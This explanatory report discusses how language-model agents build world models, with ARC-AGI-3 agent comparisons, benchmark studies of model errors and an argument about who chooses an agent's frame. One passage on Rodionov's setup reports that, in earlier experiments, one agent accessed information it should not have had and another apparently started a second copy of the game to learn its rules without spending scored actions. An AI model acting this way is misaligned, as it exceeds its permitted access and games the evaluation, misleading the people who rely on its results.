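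Rodionov's earlier agent combined an executable model, simplification prompts and replay verification. It worked, but it was unclear which of these was responsible. The 2026 study separates their effects on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games on coloured grids from the ARC Prize Foundation. The games have no instructions, so players have to work out the controls, the rules and the goal, usually over six or more levels. Before the launch, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public to establish a baseline for how many actions people need.

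The official score depends on how many levels an agent completes and how few actions it takes compared with the human baseline, so exploring lowers the score. The scores for single games fit a rule that weights each level by its number, so level 2 counts twice as much as level 1. Under that rule, an agent that completes only the first of six levels can get at most 1/21, or 4.76%.

All four of Rodionov's agents ran on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which a language model reads and writes files and runs programs. They differ in what the prompts require and, for the last one, in the files that it starts with:

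1. The *textual* agent keeps a written description of the game.
2. The *executable* agent also has to maintain a program that simulates the game, and code that plans with it. It chooses the design itself.
3. The *simplification* agent gets the simplification prompts as well.
4. The *verification* agent also gets a fixed design for the program, templates and the verifiers, along with an instruction to run them after every change.

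The study tests whether an agent does better when it must keep its model of the game as a program. It doesn't compare working with and without code, because the textual agent could still run Python and write small throwaway scripts.

Each agent played the 25 public games once with each of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, at two reasoning-length settings, high and xhigh. Nothing carried over from one game to the next. Rodionov hid the names of the games and shut off web search because, in earlier experiments, one agent had accessed information it should not have had, and another appeared to have started a second copy of the game. A second copy would have given the agent a perfect world model without using any actions.

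The table gives the average score over the 25 games and, in brackets, how many of the 183 levels the agent did not complete. The last column compares the tokens the verification and textual agents used, weighted by price: an output token counts as one, a new input token as a sixth, and a stored input token as a sixtieth.

| Model and effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification | Tokens, verification ÷ textual |
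|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 (85) | 33.54 (92) | 30.60 (88) | 39.16 (78) | 1.82 |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 40.67 (71) | 44.72 (73) | 53.10 (59) | 53.72 (45) | 2.09 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 (36) | 51.16 (53) | 58.35 (34) | 65.64 (22) | 3.25 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 72.51 (17) | 69.70 (17) | 73.09 (14) | 74.78 (12) | 3.26 |

The verification agent came first in all four rows. If the four agents were equally good, the chance of this would be 1 in 256, so it is some evidence that the package as a whole helps. But a better model or more reasoning usually made a larger difference. The average score of the four agents rose from 34 in the first row to 73 in the last, while the best and worst agents in the same row were 5 to 14 points apart.

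Having to maintain a program lowered the score in three of the four settings, by 0.6, 7.7 and 2.8 points, and raised it by 4.1 in the other. Rodionov suggests that with GPT-5.5 the requirement took effort away from solving the game. Compared with the executable agent, the simplification prompts raised the score by 3.4 to 8.4 points in three settings and lowered it by 2.9 in the weakest, GPT-5.4 at high effort. The drop fits the worry about simplifying a model before it is stable, although one small drop is weak evidence. The prompts also roughly doubled token use.

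### How far the comparison can be trusted

Each agent played each game only once per setting, and scores on single games vary widely. In the last row, the verification agent beat the textual agent on ten games, lost to it on ten and tied on five. The average difference of 2.3 points could easily be due to chance, since its standard error, calculated from the 25 per-game differences, is about 7.5. The largest loss from requiring a program, 7.7 points, has a standard error of about 5.

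One game shows how much luck affects the scores. With GPT-5.5 at xhigh, the verification agent scored 4.76 on it and completed only one of its six levels, while the textual agent scored 90.56 and the simplification agent scored 100. The verification agent had scored 100 with GPT-5.4 at xhigh and 85.93 with GPT-5.5 at high effort. If it had matched the textual agent on this game, its average would have been 3.4 points higher, more than its whole lead. Rodionov calls the failure tunnel vision. In an evaluation cut short by a computer restart, the same kind of agent took 1,008 actions on a first level for which the human baseline is 61.

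A replay check does little against tunnel vision because it shows where the agent's model fits or fails to fit past observations, not what the agent has yet to try. Rodionov's next version sent an extra prompt after a failed attempt if the agent had taken more than 50 further actions on the level. The prompt asked it to look for overlooked evidence and form a new hypothesis. The average with GPT-5.5 at xhigh rose from 74.78 to 82.01, but Rodionov had also made the game client faster, and this too was a single run on each game.

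The design also can't isolate the effect of replay verification. The verification agent got the verifiers together with the fixed program design, the templates, the helper programs and the simplification prompts. Its lead of 0.6 to 8.6 points over the simplification agent could come from any of the additions. No agent had verification without simplification. The controlling program also didn't make the agent run the verifiers, so the study measures the effect of supplying and recommending them.

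### GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games

Rodionov then ran the textual and verification agents with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the xhigh setting and the higher max setting. Both agents had the extra prompt for tunnel vision.

| Agent and effort | Score | Levels not completed | Actions | Weighted tokens, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual, xhigh | 92.34 | 5 | – | 32.32 |
| Verification, xhigh | 98.97 | 0 | 8,347 | 90.75 |
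| Textual, max | 95.97 | 0 | 10,111 | 30.60 |
| Verification, max | 98.77 | 0 | 7,758 | 103.49 |

At the max setting, the textual agent completed all 183 levels with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline of 17,135, without having to keep, simplify or verify a program. Rodionov therefore answers no to the question in the paper's title for that model at that setting, but notes that the verification agent still scored higher in both pairs.

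The benefit of verification at max was that the agent took 2,353 fewer actions than the textual agent, but it used 73 million more weighted tokens, or about 31,000 for each action saved. In a game, that isn't worthwhile unless the score depends on the number of actions. For a robot that breaks a parcel each time it learns something, using 31,000 tokens to avoid a trip might be worthwhile. The size of the saving is uncertain, though, because half of the textual agent's shortfall from 100 at max came from a single game.

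These games were public before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so both models may have seen material about them in training. Hiding the names makes recall harder, but a model could still recognise a game from its screens. The ARC Prize Foundation describes the public games as an easier demonstration set. Its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* marks results on them as self-reported, and Rodionov's results are self-reported too.

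### Verified scores

ARC Prize calls a result "verified" only if it obtained the result itself on games it keeps hidden. The highest verified scores it had reported by early September 2026 were those of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in a second one. ARC Prize's human testers could solve every game.

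Both figures come from the same model on the same games. In the standard set-up, Astra keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. In the second set-up, the system also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compresses long conversations. The 37-point gap is larger than any difference between two of Rodionov's agents at the same setting. Writing notes is a choice of state abstraction, like the summaries that Chittepu and colleagues optimised.

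OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with retained reasoning and compressed conversations. In Rodionov's study, even the older GPT-5.4 completed that game in seven of eight runs, with all four kinds of agent. Codex also keeps one conversation going through a game, which may largely explain why the textual agent did so well without a program.

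Rodionov also suggests that verification gives only a small advantage because agents without a supplied verifier write their own when they need one. Astra's behaviour supports this explanation. In a separate test where it could run code, Astra built a solver for a maze with guards, then wrote its own script to compare its predictions with what it observed. If capable models do this unprompted, supplying a replay check will add less and less, although it still guarantees that the check covers the whole log. ARC Prize also cautions that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world because they have deterministic rules and fixed goals, which are the conditions where exact replay works best.

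### Wrong conclusions in winning runs

A high score doesn't show that the agent's model of the game was right. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, studied this on the same 25 public games. They paid people to think aloud while playing, and kept 144 runs by 64 players who completed the game. They compared these with the published records of language model agents, including 119 winning runs by VISTA, Schema and OPINE-World. Schema builds an executable model of the game, and OPINE-World tests candidate programs by replaying recorded steps.

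A conclusion counted as wrong when a player or agent accepted a belief that conflicted with the game's actual code. Tentative guesses did not count. A correction counted only if it replaced that same belief.

| | Winning agent runs (119) | Winning human runs (144) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong conclusions accepted | 593 | 15 |
| Later corrected | 451 (76%) | 11 (73%) |
| Said they did not understand a rule, with no explanation | 29 | 79 |
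| Attempts that failed to reach a stated goal | 822 | 1,002 |

By these figures, the agents accepted about five wrong conclusions per run, and the people accepted one in every ten runs. The two counts are not comparable, because agents write down their reasoning, notes and code as definite claims that a researcher can check, whereas people talking over a game leave a lot unsaid, as Liu and colleagues point out. People also spoke more vaguely. Half of the human runs contained a description that left out details, compared with 14% of the agent runs. Vague descriptions leave less to get wrong, since someone who says only that an enemy follows the player's path has made no claim about how many moves it lags behind.

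The last row of the table suggests that much of the gap comes from differences in what gets recorded. Failed attempts are usually visible in the actions themselves, and people and agents both had about seven per run. If the agents misunderstood the games fifty times as often, they would probably have failed more often too.

The comparison is also limited to winning runs, so it leaves out the players and agents whose mistakes stopped them from finishing. The agents used different models and budgets, and Liu and colleagues present their comparisons as descriptive. GPT-5.6 Sol did part of the labelling. The researchers checked samples of three kinds of label by hand and found them 97% to 100% correct, but they report no such figure for the error labels.

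The similar correction rates, 76% and 73%, are also weak evidence, since one more corrected human case would raise the second figure by seven points. The 142 wrong conclusions without a recorded correction are more informative, because the agents that held them won anyway. Some of these agents may have dropped the conclusion without recording it. Others probably kept a false rule that never mattered again. Rodionov reports that ARC Prize's analysis of 160 other runs also includes agents that completed a level without learning a rule that worked on later ones.

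## Finding errors that come from the language model's background knowledge

A replay check can show that a rule is false but not where the rule came from, and the remedy depends on the source. Suppose two delivery robots each have one false rule. The first robot's log covers ten trips in a dry month, and its rule is that the short route always succeeds. The second robot works in the building with the rubber floor, and its rule is that wet floors break parcels.

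The first rule comes from too few records. A robot with a log from a wetter month probably wouldn't have it, and the first wet day will show that it is wrong. The second rule comes from the language model's background knowledge, so every robot whose frame the same model writes is likely to have it. Waiting for more records won't correct it, because the rule keeps the robot out of the wet corridor, where it would have to go to test the rule.

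An agent can fail even when its world model is correct. In tests on a version of Minesweeper in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), the planner won at most 3% of episodes on the medium and hard boards even with the true model, partly because it could look only one or two steps ahead. Where the true rules are available, it makes sense to run the planner with them before attributing failures to the language model.

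### Usual rules that do not hold

In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the current state of a software system, a call to one of its tools and the tool's source code. The models had to predict the tool's reply and the resulting changes to the state. The results are only indirect evidence about frames, because the models weren't writing world models, but they do show what a model may do when it is given the correct rule.

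One call added three wildlife sightings to a database, and the real tool accepted all three. Of the six models whose predictions the paper describes, four predicted a rejection. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 gave the same false reason, that latitudes such as 38.75 were invalid. DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted that the tool would reject the sightings as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than 11 days apart. The tool's code contains neither check. Many real databases have such checks, which probably explains these predictions, but those checks would have accepted these records too.

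In another case, four models predicted the same plausible status for a piece of returned equipment, but the code never assigns that status. In a third, the prompt listed a task as "in progress", and DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted an error on the grounds that the task was already complete.

These cases don't show how common such errors are, because Liu, Hui and colleagues chose them as illustrations, and neither do the overall scores. The models got the new state right for only 10% to 23% of the calls that changed it, but many of the failures were omitted fields, and about a quarter of the failures on larger changes involved values, such as clock times, that no model could have known.

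A language model that writes a frame may also have a manual, and the manual can be wrong. In *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave models conflicting information. Their chess questions showed the board as a grid of letters. One condition also gave the position in a standard one-line notation that had two pieces swapped. GPT-5.5's error rate rose from 0.3% to 4.0% on about 350 questions, and o3's rose from 2.0% to 6.0%. Weaker models, which already got a third or more of the questions wrong, changed little or improved.

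The same researchers placed notice boards in small grid worlds and concluded that models consistently trust written text over what they observe, but their results on the hardest levels are more mixed. On one puzzle, Claude Opus 4.6 got 28% of the questions wrong with no notice, 42% with an accurate notice and 35% with a notice that misstated the rule. Nine of the 15 model settings made fewer mistakes with the false notice than with the accurate one. So the notices affected the answers, but did not reliably move them toward the written text.

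### Familiar games

The best-known evidence that language models impose a familiar structure on a new problem comes from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. In May 2026, ARC Prize examined 160 recorded attempts at the benchmark's games by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on its hidden games. According to *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, staff wrote a correct strategy for each game, coding agents compared the models' written reasoning with it, and a person checked the findings.

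The models repeatedly mistook unfamiliar games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Breakout or Pong. GPT-5.5, for example, mistook a game about key combinations for Breakout. A model could base its theory of the whole game on a slight visual resemblance, then waste actions trying things that only the familiar game would allow.

A model could also win a level with a false rule. Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions while assuming that a click teleported the character. The next level required matching shapes and pushing, and the model never recovered. The recording doesn't show whether the teleporting idea came from other games or from too few clicks.

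The analysis gives no counts for these failures, and ARC Prize describes a different one as the most common. The models often noticed what an action did but didn't turn the observation into a general rule, which is a failure to learn from the records. GPT-5.5's reasoning also came from a separate run designed to elicit fuller descriptions, which its ordinary runs did not return. A model may also mention Tetris without choosing its move because of it.

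OpenAI later traced some of the confusion in GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to the standard test set-up, which discards earlier reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again at each step. When the set-up retained its reasoning and compressed the conversation, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Having to guess the game again at each step might also explain why GPT-5.5 correctly identified a mirror effect in one game and then guessed Tetris, Frogger and Pong in turn. It explains less well why Claude Opus 4.7 kept a false rule from one level to the next.

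### Omissions and features without good words

A frame can also omit something relevant because texts seldom mention it. In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) had six models write detailed kitchen plans for 100 recipes and ran the plans in a simulator that tracks contamination. In their main example, a robot slices raw chicken on a board, cooks the chicken, and then prepares salad vegetables on the same unwashed board. Every step is possible, so checking preconditions does not catch the contamination.

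Depending on the model, 29% to 56% of plans contained a hidden failure of this kind, such as contaminated food or a missing ingredient. GPT-5.4 had the most, at 56 of 100. When it revised its plans with a checklist that mentioned food safety, appliance safety and missing steps, the number fell to 14. This suggests the model knew about dirty boards but didn't use that knowledge until it had the checklist. The checklist helped Gemini 3 Flash much less, reducing the number of plans with hidden failures from 32 to 29.

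The plans may have left out washing the board because recipes rarely mention it, but Lu and colleagues did not test that explanation. Also, the models were writing plans, not frames.

People also leave out obvious facts when they describe a problem. In *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers*, Huang and Zhang (2024) point out that someone who describes picking up a block won't usually add that the hand is then no longer empty. They described the same block-stacking problems in wording that ranged from almost literal PDDL to natural prose, and every model did better when the wording was closer to PDDL. Missing preconditions and effects were the largest group of errors in the PDDL domains that Hu and colleagues examined.

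Other features are hard to put into words. Suppose parcels break when one of the robot's wheel bearings is worn, and the only sign is a small change in the pitch of the motor. A language model may propose "the wheel is damaged", but it has no basis for proposing the frequency that separates good bearings from bad ones. Two earlier results are consistent with this. Captioning programs described relevant objects poorly, and in one kitchen task the only useful new predicate was a numerical threshold generated by a grammar, not by the vision-language model.

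The closest controlled comparison is in HalluWorld, where models answered questions about scenes presented either as a list of objects in words or as a map drawn in characters. GPT-4o got 6.8% wrong with lists and 13.6% with maps, and GPT-5.5 got 1.1% wrong with lists and 3.1% with maps. The two formats did not cover exactly the same levels, and the questions tested whether a model could read a layout, not whether it would include a spatial feature in a frame.

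### Renaming the variables

All these explanations appeal to the model's background knowledge, but they mostly infer its role from what the errors look like. A more direct test is to remove the names through which the model recalls what it knows, while keeping the records the same:

1. Replace every meaningful name in the description and the records with a neutral code, so that "floor" becomes `v3` and "wet" becomes `b` throughout.
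2. Have the language model write ten frames from the original version and ten from the coded one.
3. Translate the codes back, and list the rules that appear only in the frames with the original names.
4. Look for records that support those rules.

The result is positive if a rule appears in, say, nine of the ten frames with names and none of the ten without, and no record is evidence for or against it. For example, the rule that wet floors break parcels should give a positive result if the delivery robot's log covers only dry days. A positive result shows that the rule came from the language model's background knowledge, but it doesn't show that the rule is false, since wet floors may well break parcels in this building.

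Researchers have used renaming mostly to test whether models can plan. The standard example is Mystery Blocksworld, a block-stacking problem that gives actions and predicates unrelated names, such as "attack" for picking up a block. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), a language model trained to plan produced no valid plans on a renamed problem and reverted to the original problem's actions. Huang and Zhang found that GPT-4o, planning directly, solved 33 of 100 ordinary block problems and none of the renamed ones.

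Newer models lose much less performance when the names in a task are meaningless. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) replaced all names with random strings in 360 new planning tasks from eight domains. The models tested date from 2025, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released in 2026.

| Model | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random strings | Change |
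|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |

A classical planner solves the same tasks whatever the names are, and the best one solved 234. The models received complete and correct rules, so they did not need the names either. The drop therefore measures how much a model relies on names, not how many false rules it would write.

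When the model writes the rules, the effect of names depends on how much the model has to infer. In Huang and Zhang's test, GPT-4o wrote PDDL that led to correct plans for 60 of the ordinary block problems and 70 of the renamed ones. The descriptions in this comparison spelled out every precondition and effect, so the model didn't need background knowledge to fill any gaps. The renaming test is most informative when the description leaves something out.

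A model may also recognise a problem from its structure. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning shows that it consistently recognised four of the eight domains despite the random strings, including Sokoban, which it identified from a grid and pushable boxes. Recognition doesn't seem to explain its score, though, because it lost seven tasks in the four domains it recognised and seven in the other four.

The choice of codes matters too. Mystery Blocksworld uses words such as "pain" and "province", which have their own associations. An appendix to *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) shows a safety filter stopping Gemini 1.5 Pro's answer to such a problem. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) avoids these associations by using codes such as "pred7" and "act3". The 2024 paper also contains a prompt for translating the strange words back into block-stacking terms. Such a prompt is a useful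 control, because if a model can restore the ordinary names, the codes haven't hidden the domain from it and a negative result means little.

### Changing one rule against convention

Renaming shows which rules depend on names, but a different test is needed to see whether the model writes rules that match the records when they contradict a convention. This test needs a simulator whose rules the tester controls. The tester makes two versions that differ in one rule, which follows convention in one version and reverses it in the other, and collects the same number of records of that rule from each. The language model then writes a frame from each set of records.

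For the delivery robot, the reversed version could make wet floors harmless and dry floors slippery, with 20 trips on each. The test detects an error from background knowledge if the model gets the conventional version right but writes that wet floors break parcels in the reversed one. Both versions have the same number of relevant records, so a shortage of data can't explain the difference. Tang and colleagues ran a milder test when they added teleporters to Sokoban, because the teleporters added a rule without contradicting an existing one.

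Two levels in HalluWorld have the same layout but different rules. In one, every effect in a short chain of events is permanent once triggered. In the other, a gate locks again when the agent removes the key. The table shows how often some of the models answered questions about these levels wrongly when there was no notice board.

| Model | Effects are permanent | Gate locks again |
|---|---|---|
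| GPT-5.5 | 36% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25% | 7% |
| o3 | 19% | 26% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81% | 100% |

Eleven of the 15 model settings made more mistakes when the effects were permanent. Liu, Gangal and colleagues designed the level to detect whether models assume that gates close again, which would produce this pattern. But questions about permanent effects might also be harder for another reason. Running both levels with scrambled names would help to distinguish these explanations, because a gap caused by the assumption about gates should shrink when the model no longer knows that the object is a gate.

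More reasoning didn't remove the mistakes. Across all the levels about cause and effect, Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate rose from 20% to 24% when it reasoned at length first, and GPT-5.5's stayed at about 25% at every reasoning setting.

### Varying a variable the frame dropped

Neither test finds a relevant fact that the language model left out of the world model. To find one, someone has to change the fact in the world and see whether the result changes. This can't be done in the world model, because a program that doesn't track whether the floor is wet predicts the same result either way.

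The tester lists the variables that are in the raw observations but not in the frame, such as the floor's condition, the wall colour and the time of day. For each variable, the robot repeats the same action at different values of that variable, with everything else as similar as possible. The result is positive if the outcomes differ by more than chance would explain.

How many repetitions this takes depends on the size of the effect. Suppose the robot drops 2% of parcels on a dry floor and 20% on a damp one. It then has a 96% chance of dropping three or more parcels in 30 damp trips, compared with 2% if damp made no difference. So 30 trips are enough to find this effect, but detecting an increase from 2% to 4% would take many more.

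When there are many dropped variables and the effect is large, the tester can change several at once. If changing 16 variables together makes no difference, all 16 are probably irrelevant, although two effects could cancel out. If it does make a difference and only one variable is responsible, the tester can find it in four more tests by changing half of the remaining candidates each time.

This test only covers variables that someone can name or record. A language model can help by listing what it left out and why, and the SIMMER result suggests that a checklist of topics would prompt it to list more. But the test will miss the worn bearing if nobody thinks of it and no sensor records the motor's pitch.

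### Comparing frames from different models

The fourth test needs no simulator or extra trips. Several language models, preferably from different developers, each write a frame from the same description and records. The tester then runs the plans from each frame in the others, as Oswald and colleagues did with PDDL domains. If a plan works in one frame and fails in another, at least one of the two frames is wrong about that situation, and the tester knows which trip to try next.

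Agreement between samples from the same language model is much weaker evidence that a rule is correct. Suppose the model writes ten frames for the delivery robot, and all ten include the rule that wet floors break parcels. The model has no data from the building, so it would have written the rule just as often if the floor were rubber. The ten samples show how strongly the model assumes the rule, but they give no evidence about the floor.

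Models from different developers learn from much of the same text, so they can share a convention too. To see what this does, suppose that with probability $c$ all the models repeat a convention whatever the facts are, and that otherwise each one judges independently and is right 80% of the time. If $k$ models all conclude that the wet floor is slippery, the odds that it is slippery increase by the factor

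$$\frac{c+(1-c)\,0.8^{k}}{c+(1-c)\,0.2^{k}}.$$

The table shows the resulting probability for an engineer who starts at 50%.

| Models that agree | No shared convention ($c=0$) | Shared convention half the time ($c=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% |
| 3 | 98% | 60% |
| 10 | practically certain | 53% |

When language models share a convention, agreement among three of them is no stronger evidence than one model's answer, and agreement among ten is weaker. Ten independent models that were each right 80% of the time would all be right only about one time in ten, so unanimity mostly indicates that the models are repeating the convention.

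The numbers in this example are made up, but EnvSimBench shows that different models can share an error. The three models that invented the same invalid latitudes came from Google, OpenAI and Zhipu. A majority vote of the six models would have rejected three valid records.

### Learning from few examples

The background knowledge that all four tests treat as a possible source of error is also arguably what makes the method work. Suppose the robot's log records five yes-or-no facts about each trip, which allow 32 combinations, and its ten short-route trips covered ten different combinations. Each of the other 22 could mean success or failure, so $2^{22}$, or about 4.2 million, different rules match the log. The learner needs some basis other than the log for choosing among them, and general knowledge about floors is better than chance.

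The results support this objection. WorldCoder learned Sokoban from far less experience than deep reinforcement learning did, although GPT-4 had certainly read about the game. GPT-5 solved 53 more planning tasks when the names were meaningful. In the ARC Prize recordings, Claude Opus 4.7 identified mirrored movement in one game by its fourth step and completed the level. Guessing from resemblance helped it there but misled models in other games.

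Background knowledge therefore belongs in the frame, but not every rule it supplies should be trusted. The renaming test shows which rules the records support, and the engineer can then decide which of the others are worth a trial.

For the wet floor, the trial is one trip down the short route on a wet day. By the earlier figures, the robot loses 17 if the floor is slippery and gains about 330 a year if it is rubber. The expected gain over a year exceeds the expected loss if the chance that the floor is rubber is more than about 5% (17 / 347).

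## Who chooses the frame when a language model proposes it

The engineer in that example still has a choice. She knows that the rule about wet floors came from the language model, and she can decide whether to risk a parcel on testing it. An engineer who never reads the file doesn't have that choice, and neither does the planner, which can only compare the options that the file contains. This suggests that part of the decision has moved to the language model. The argument has three premises:

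1. An agent that computes a decision always does so inside some frame.
2. The frame affects how good the decision is, so choosing the frame is a decision too.
3. Something other than the agent makes that choice.

If all three hold, another system now makes one of the agent's decisions. This decision would be important for the delivery robot, because the same planner earns 9.1, 7 or 4 a day depending on its frame, and a better planner would not change those figures.

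A computed decision needs a frame almost by definition, because a computation needs inputs of some fixed form. Even a neural network that turns camera images directly into movements has a frame, with pixels as its states and motor commands as its actions. It has no written rules, but it still depends on assumptions about the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) ranks ways of modelling the world by how much safety they could provide, and in its lowest category the assumptions are implicit in the training data. So an agent can have a frame that nobody wrote down or deliberately chose.

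### Deciding how to decide

The claim that choosing a frame is itself a decision leads to a regress. If the agent computes that decision, it needs a second frame that lists the candidate frames and predicts how well each will work. Choosing the second frame is also a decision, which needs a third, and so on without end. Savage avoided this regress by leaving the choice of a small world to judgment and experience.

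Suppose the engineer wants to compare a frame that includes floor wetness with one that leaves it out. She simulates a year of deliveries with each. If her simulator has wet floors that break parcels on 30% of days, the frame with wetness earns 9.1 a day and the other earns 7, so she picks the first. If her simulator assumes that the short route always succeeds, both frames earn 10, and she picks the one without wetness because it is simpler. The robot then takes the short route every day and earns 4. She doesn't catch the error because the simulator has the same false rule as the frame it was supposed to test. Comparing several simulators would help only if at least one of them included wet floors.

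Each further level of comparison also takes time, and working out whether it is worth the time is another calculation. Anyone who reaches a decision has therefore stopped at some level without having calculated that it was the right place to stop. People and machines do reach decisions despite this regress, so at some level the frame comes from something other than a computed comparison of frames, such as habit, training, an engineer's judgment or a fixed procedure.

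The premise is therefore too strong. Something can affect the quality of a decision without being a decision, as the weather does for the delivery robot. It is still true that other frames were available, that something picked one of them, and that the pick affected the result. This weaker premise is enough for the rest of the argument, as long as "decision" in the conclusion doesn't mean that anyone weighed the alternatives.

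### A trained response instead of a comparison

A language model that lists the relevant facts can stop the regress in this way. It learned from large amounts of text which facts people mention in which situations, and it produces the list without computing how well the robot would do with each possible one. It therefore needs no practice episodes.

The drawback is that the procedure doesn't have to take into account how much harm a bad frame would do. Suppose a fire door on a robot's short route is locked one day in a hundred. If a locked door means a detour with a penalty of 3, tracking the door gains only 0.03 a day on average, and leaving it out of the frame is reasonable. If the robot carries blood to an operating theatre and the delay has a penalty of 10,000, tracking the door gains 100 a day on average. A method that compared the penalties would leave the door out in the first case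 and include it in the second. A language model might give the same list in both cases, or it might add the door in the second because texts about hospitals mention emergencies, and so reach the right answer without the calculation.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how developers first train these models to predict the next piece of text and then adjust them towards responses that people rank highly. Neither stage has to include examples of broken parcels. But Millière and Buckner also warn against inferring what a model can do from what its developers trained it on. A current model that reasons before it answers can easily multiply 1% by 10,000 if someone gives it both numbers or if it asks for them. It is then calculating which frame to use, but the facts in that calculation are again the ones its training led it to consider, so the regress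 stops one level up.

### Choosing a representation by its value

Psychologists have tested a precise account of what makes a simplification good. Ho, Abel and colleagues (*People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, 2021; published in *Nature* in 2022) assume that a person planning a task attends to only some of its causes and effects. For example, someone moving a coffee table may consider how the table will move but forget the couch behind them. Their plan then works in their head, but they back into the couch when they carry it out.

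The value of a simplified representation $c$ is

$$\mathrm{VOR}(c)=U(\pi_c)-|c|,$$

where $\pi_c$ is the best plan within the representation, $U(\pi_c)$ is what that plan earns in the real task, and $|c|$ is the number of effects that the representation contains. The distinction between the plan's value in the representation and its value in reality is what matters here, because the false rule about the short route looks worth 10 and earns 4.

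Suppose that tracking each extra fact reduces the value of the delivery robot's frame by 0.5 a day. A frame with neither wetness nor wall colour is worth 7, one with only wetness is worth 9.1 − 0.5 = 8.6, and one with both is worth 9.1 − 1 = 8.1. The rule therefore keeps wetness and drops wall colour. If tracking a fact reduced the value by more than 2.1 a day, the rule would drop wetness as well, so under this account an omitted distinction isn't always a mistake.

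In the main experiment, 161 people moved a dot through 12 on-screen mazes, each with a different set of seven obstacles. Each step and each obstacle in the representation carried a penalty of 1, so an obstacle was worth considering only if doing so saved more than one step. After each maze, participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. Their ratings were higher for the obstacles the model predicted they would consider.

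People also notice things near their path, whether or not they are planning. Ho and colleagues therefore designed further mazes in which some obstacles mattered a lot for the plan but were far from the best route, and tested whether participants remembered them. The model still predicted what people remembered after the researchers accounted for the answers of two other groups, one that had only looked at the same patterns and one that had followed a trail through the maze without having to plan. The researchers also compared the model with ten other explanations, such as distance from the path. On every measure, the model ranked first or second in how much removing it from the combined analysis worsened the fit.

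This is good evidence that people's attention in a small, fully visible maze follows the value of the representation, but not that they calculate that value. To obtain the predictions, the researchers' program listed all 128 subsets of each maze's seven obstacles, found the best plan for each subset and tested it in the real maze. The researchers say that this does not describe how people do it. With 30 facts instead of seven obstacles, the program would have to make more than a billion plans. It also needs the complete, correct maze to work out $U(\pi_c)$, and an agent that already had that maze would need a frame much less.

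The rule therefore defines a good frame but gives no practical way to find one. Some systems in earlier sections approximate it by measuring performance. Chittepu and colleagues' search for summaries maximised the agent's success rate minus a penalty for the number of tokens in its input, which has the same form as the rule. A language model proposed the programs, but the search chose between them by measured results, so the effect of a bad frame on performance did influence the choice.

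The same rule can work in reverse, to infer from a person's behaviour what their simplified representation contained. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) does this for driving, where an overtaking driver does better to consider the other cars on the road as well as the one being passed. An engineer could do the same with a robot whose frame she can't read. If the robot takes the long route on dry days as well as wet ones, its frame probably doesn't distinguish them.

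### Who decides what in five systems

The claim that something other than the agent chooses the frame still needs testing. Choosing a frame involves several jobs, which the systems in earlier sections divide differently. In the table, "vocabulary" means the set of terms available for describing the world in a frame.

| System | Who sets the vocabulary | Who proposes | Who selects | What can overrule the result |
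|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-Guided Abstraction | Researchers, with a list of object types and colours | Nobody, since the list is fixed | GPT-4 | A person, if one checks the selection |
| From Pixels to Predicates | A vision-language model, with additions from a grammar | The same two | A search that scores sets of predicates on demonstrations | Nothing after training |
| Guan and colleagues' PDDL system | A language model, from a person's description | The language model | The language model, since it writes one version | A syntax checker, and a person who reads PDDL |
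| TheoryCoder-2 | GPT-4o, guided by worked examples from people | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | Failed predictions, but only for the Python transition program |
| Rodionov's ARC-AGI-3 agents | The coding agent | The coding agent | The coding agent | Recorded screens, if the agent compares its model with them |

No language model sets the whole frame in these systems. Engineers built the robots' skills, and the games' designers fixed the available moves and what counts as winning, although the ARC-AGI-3 agents had to discover the goal. The language models mostly supply the states and the rules.

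The language model and the search also control the frame in different ways, because the search can reject a predicate but can't add one the model didn't propose. Suppose the model proposes "the floor is wet" in 90% of runs, and the search keeps it in 95% of those runs. The finished frame then includes wetness in 85.5% of all runs, and a search that always kept the predicate would raise this only to 90%.

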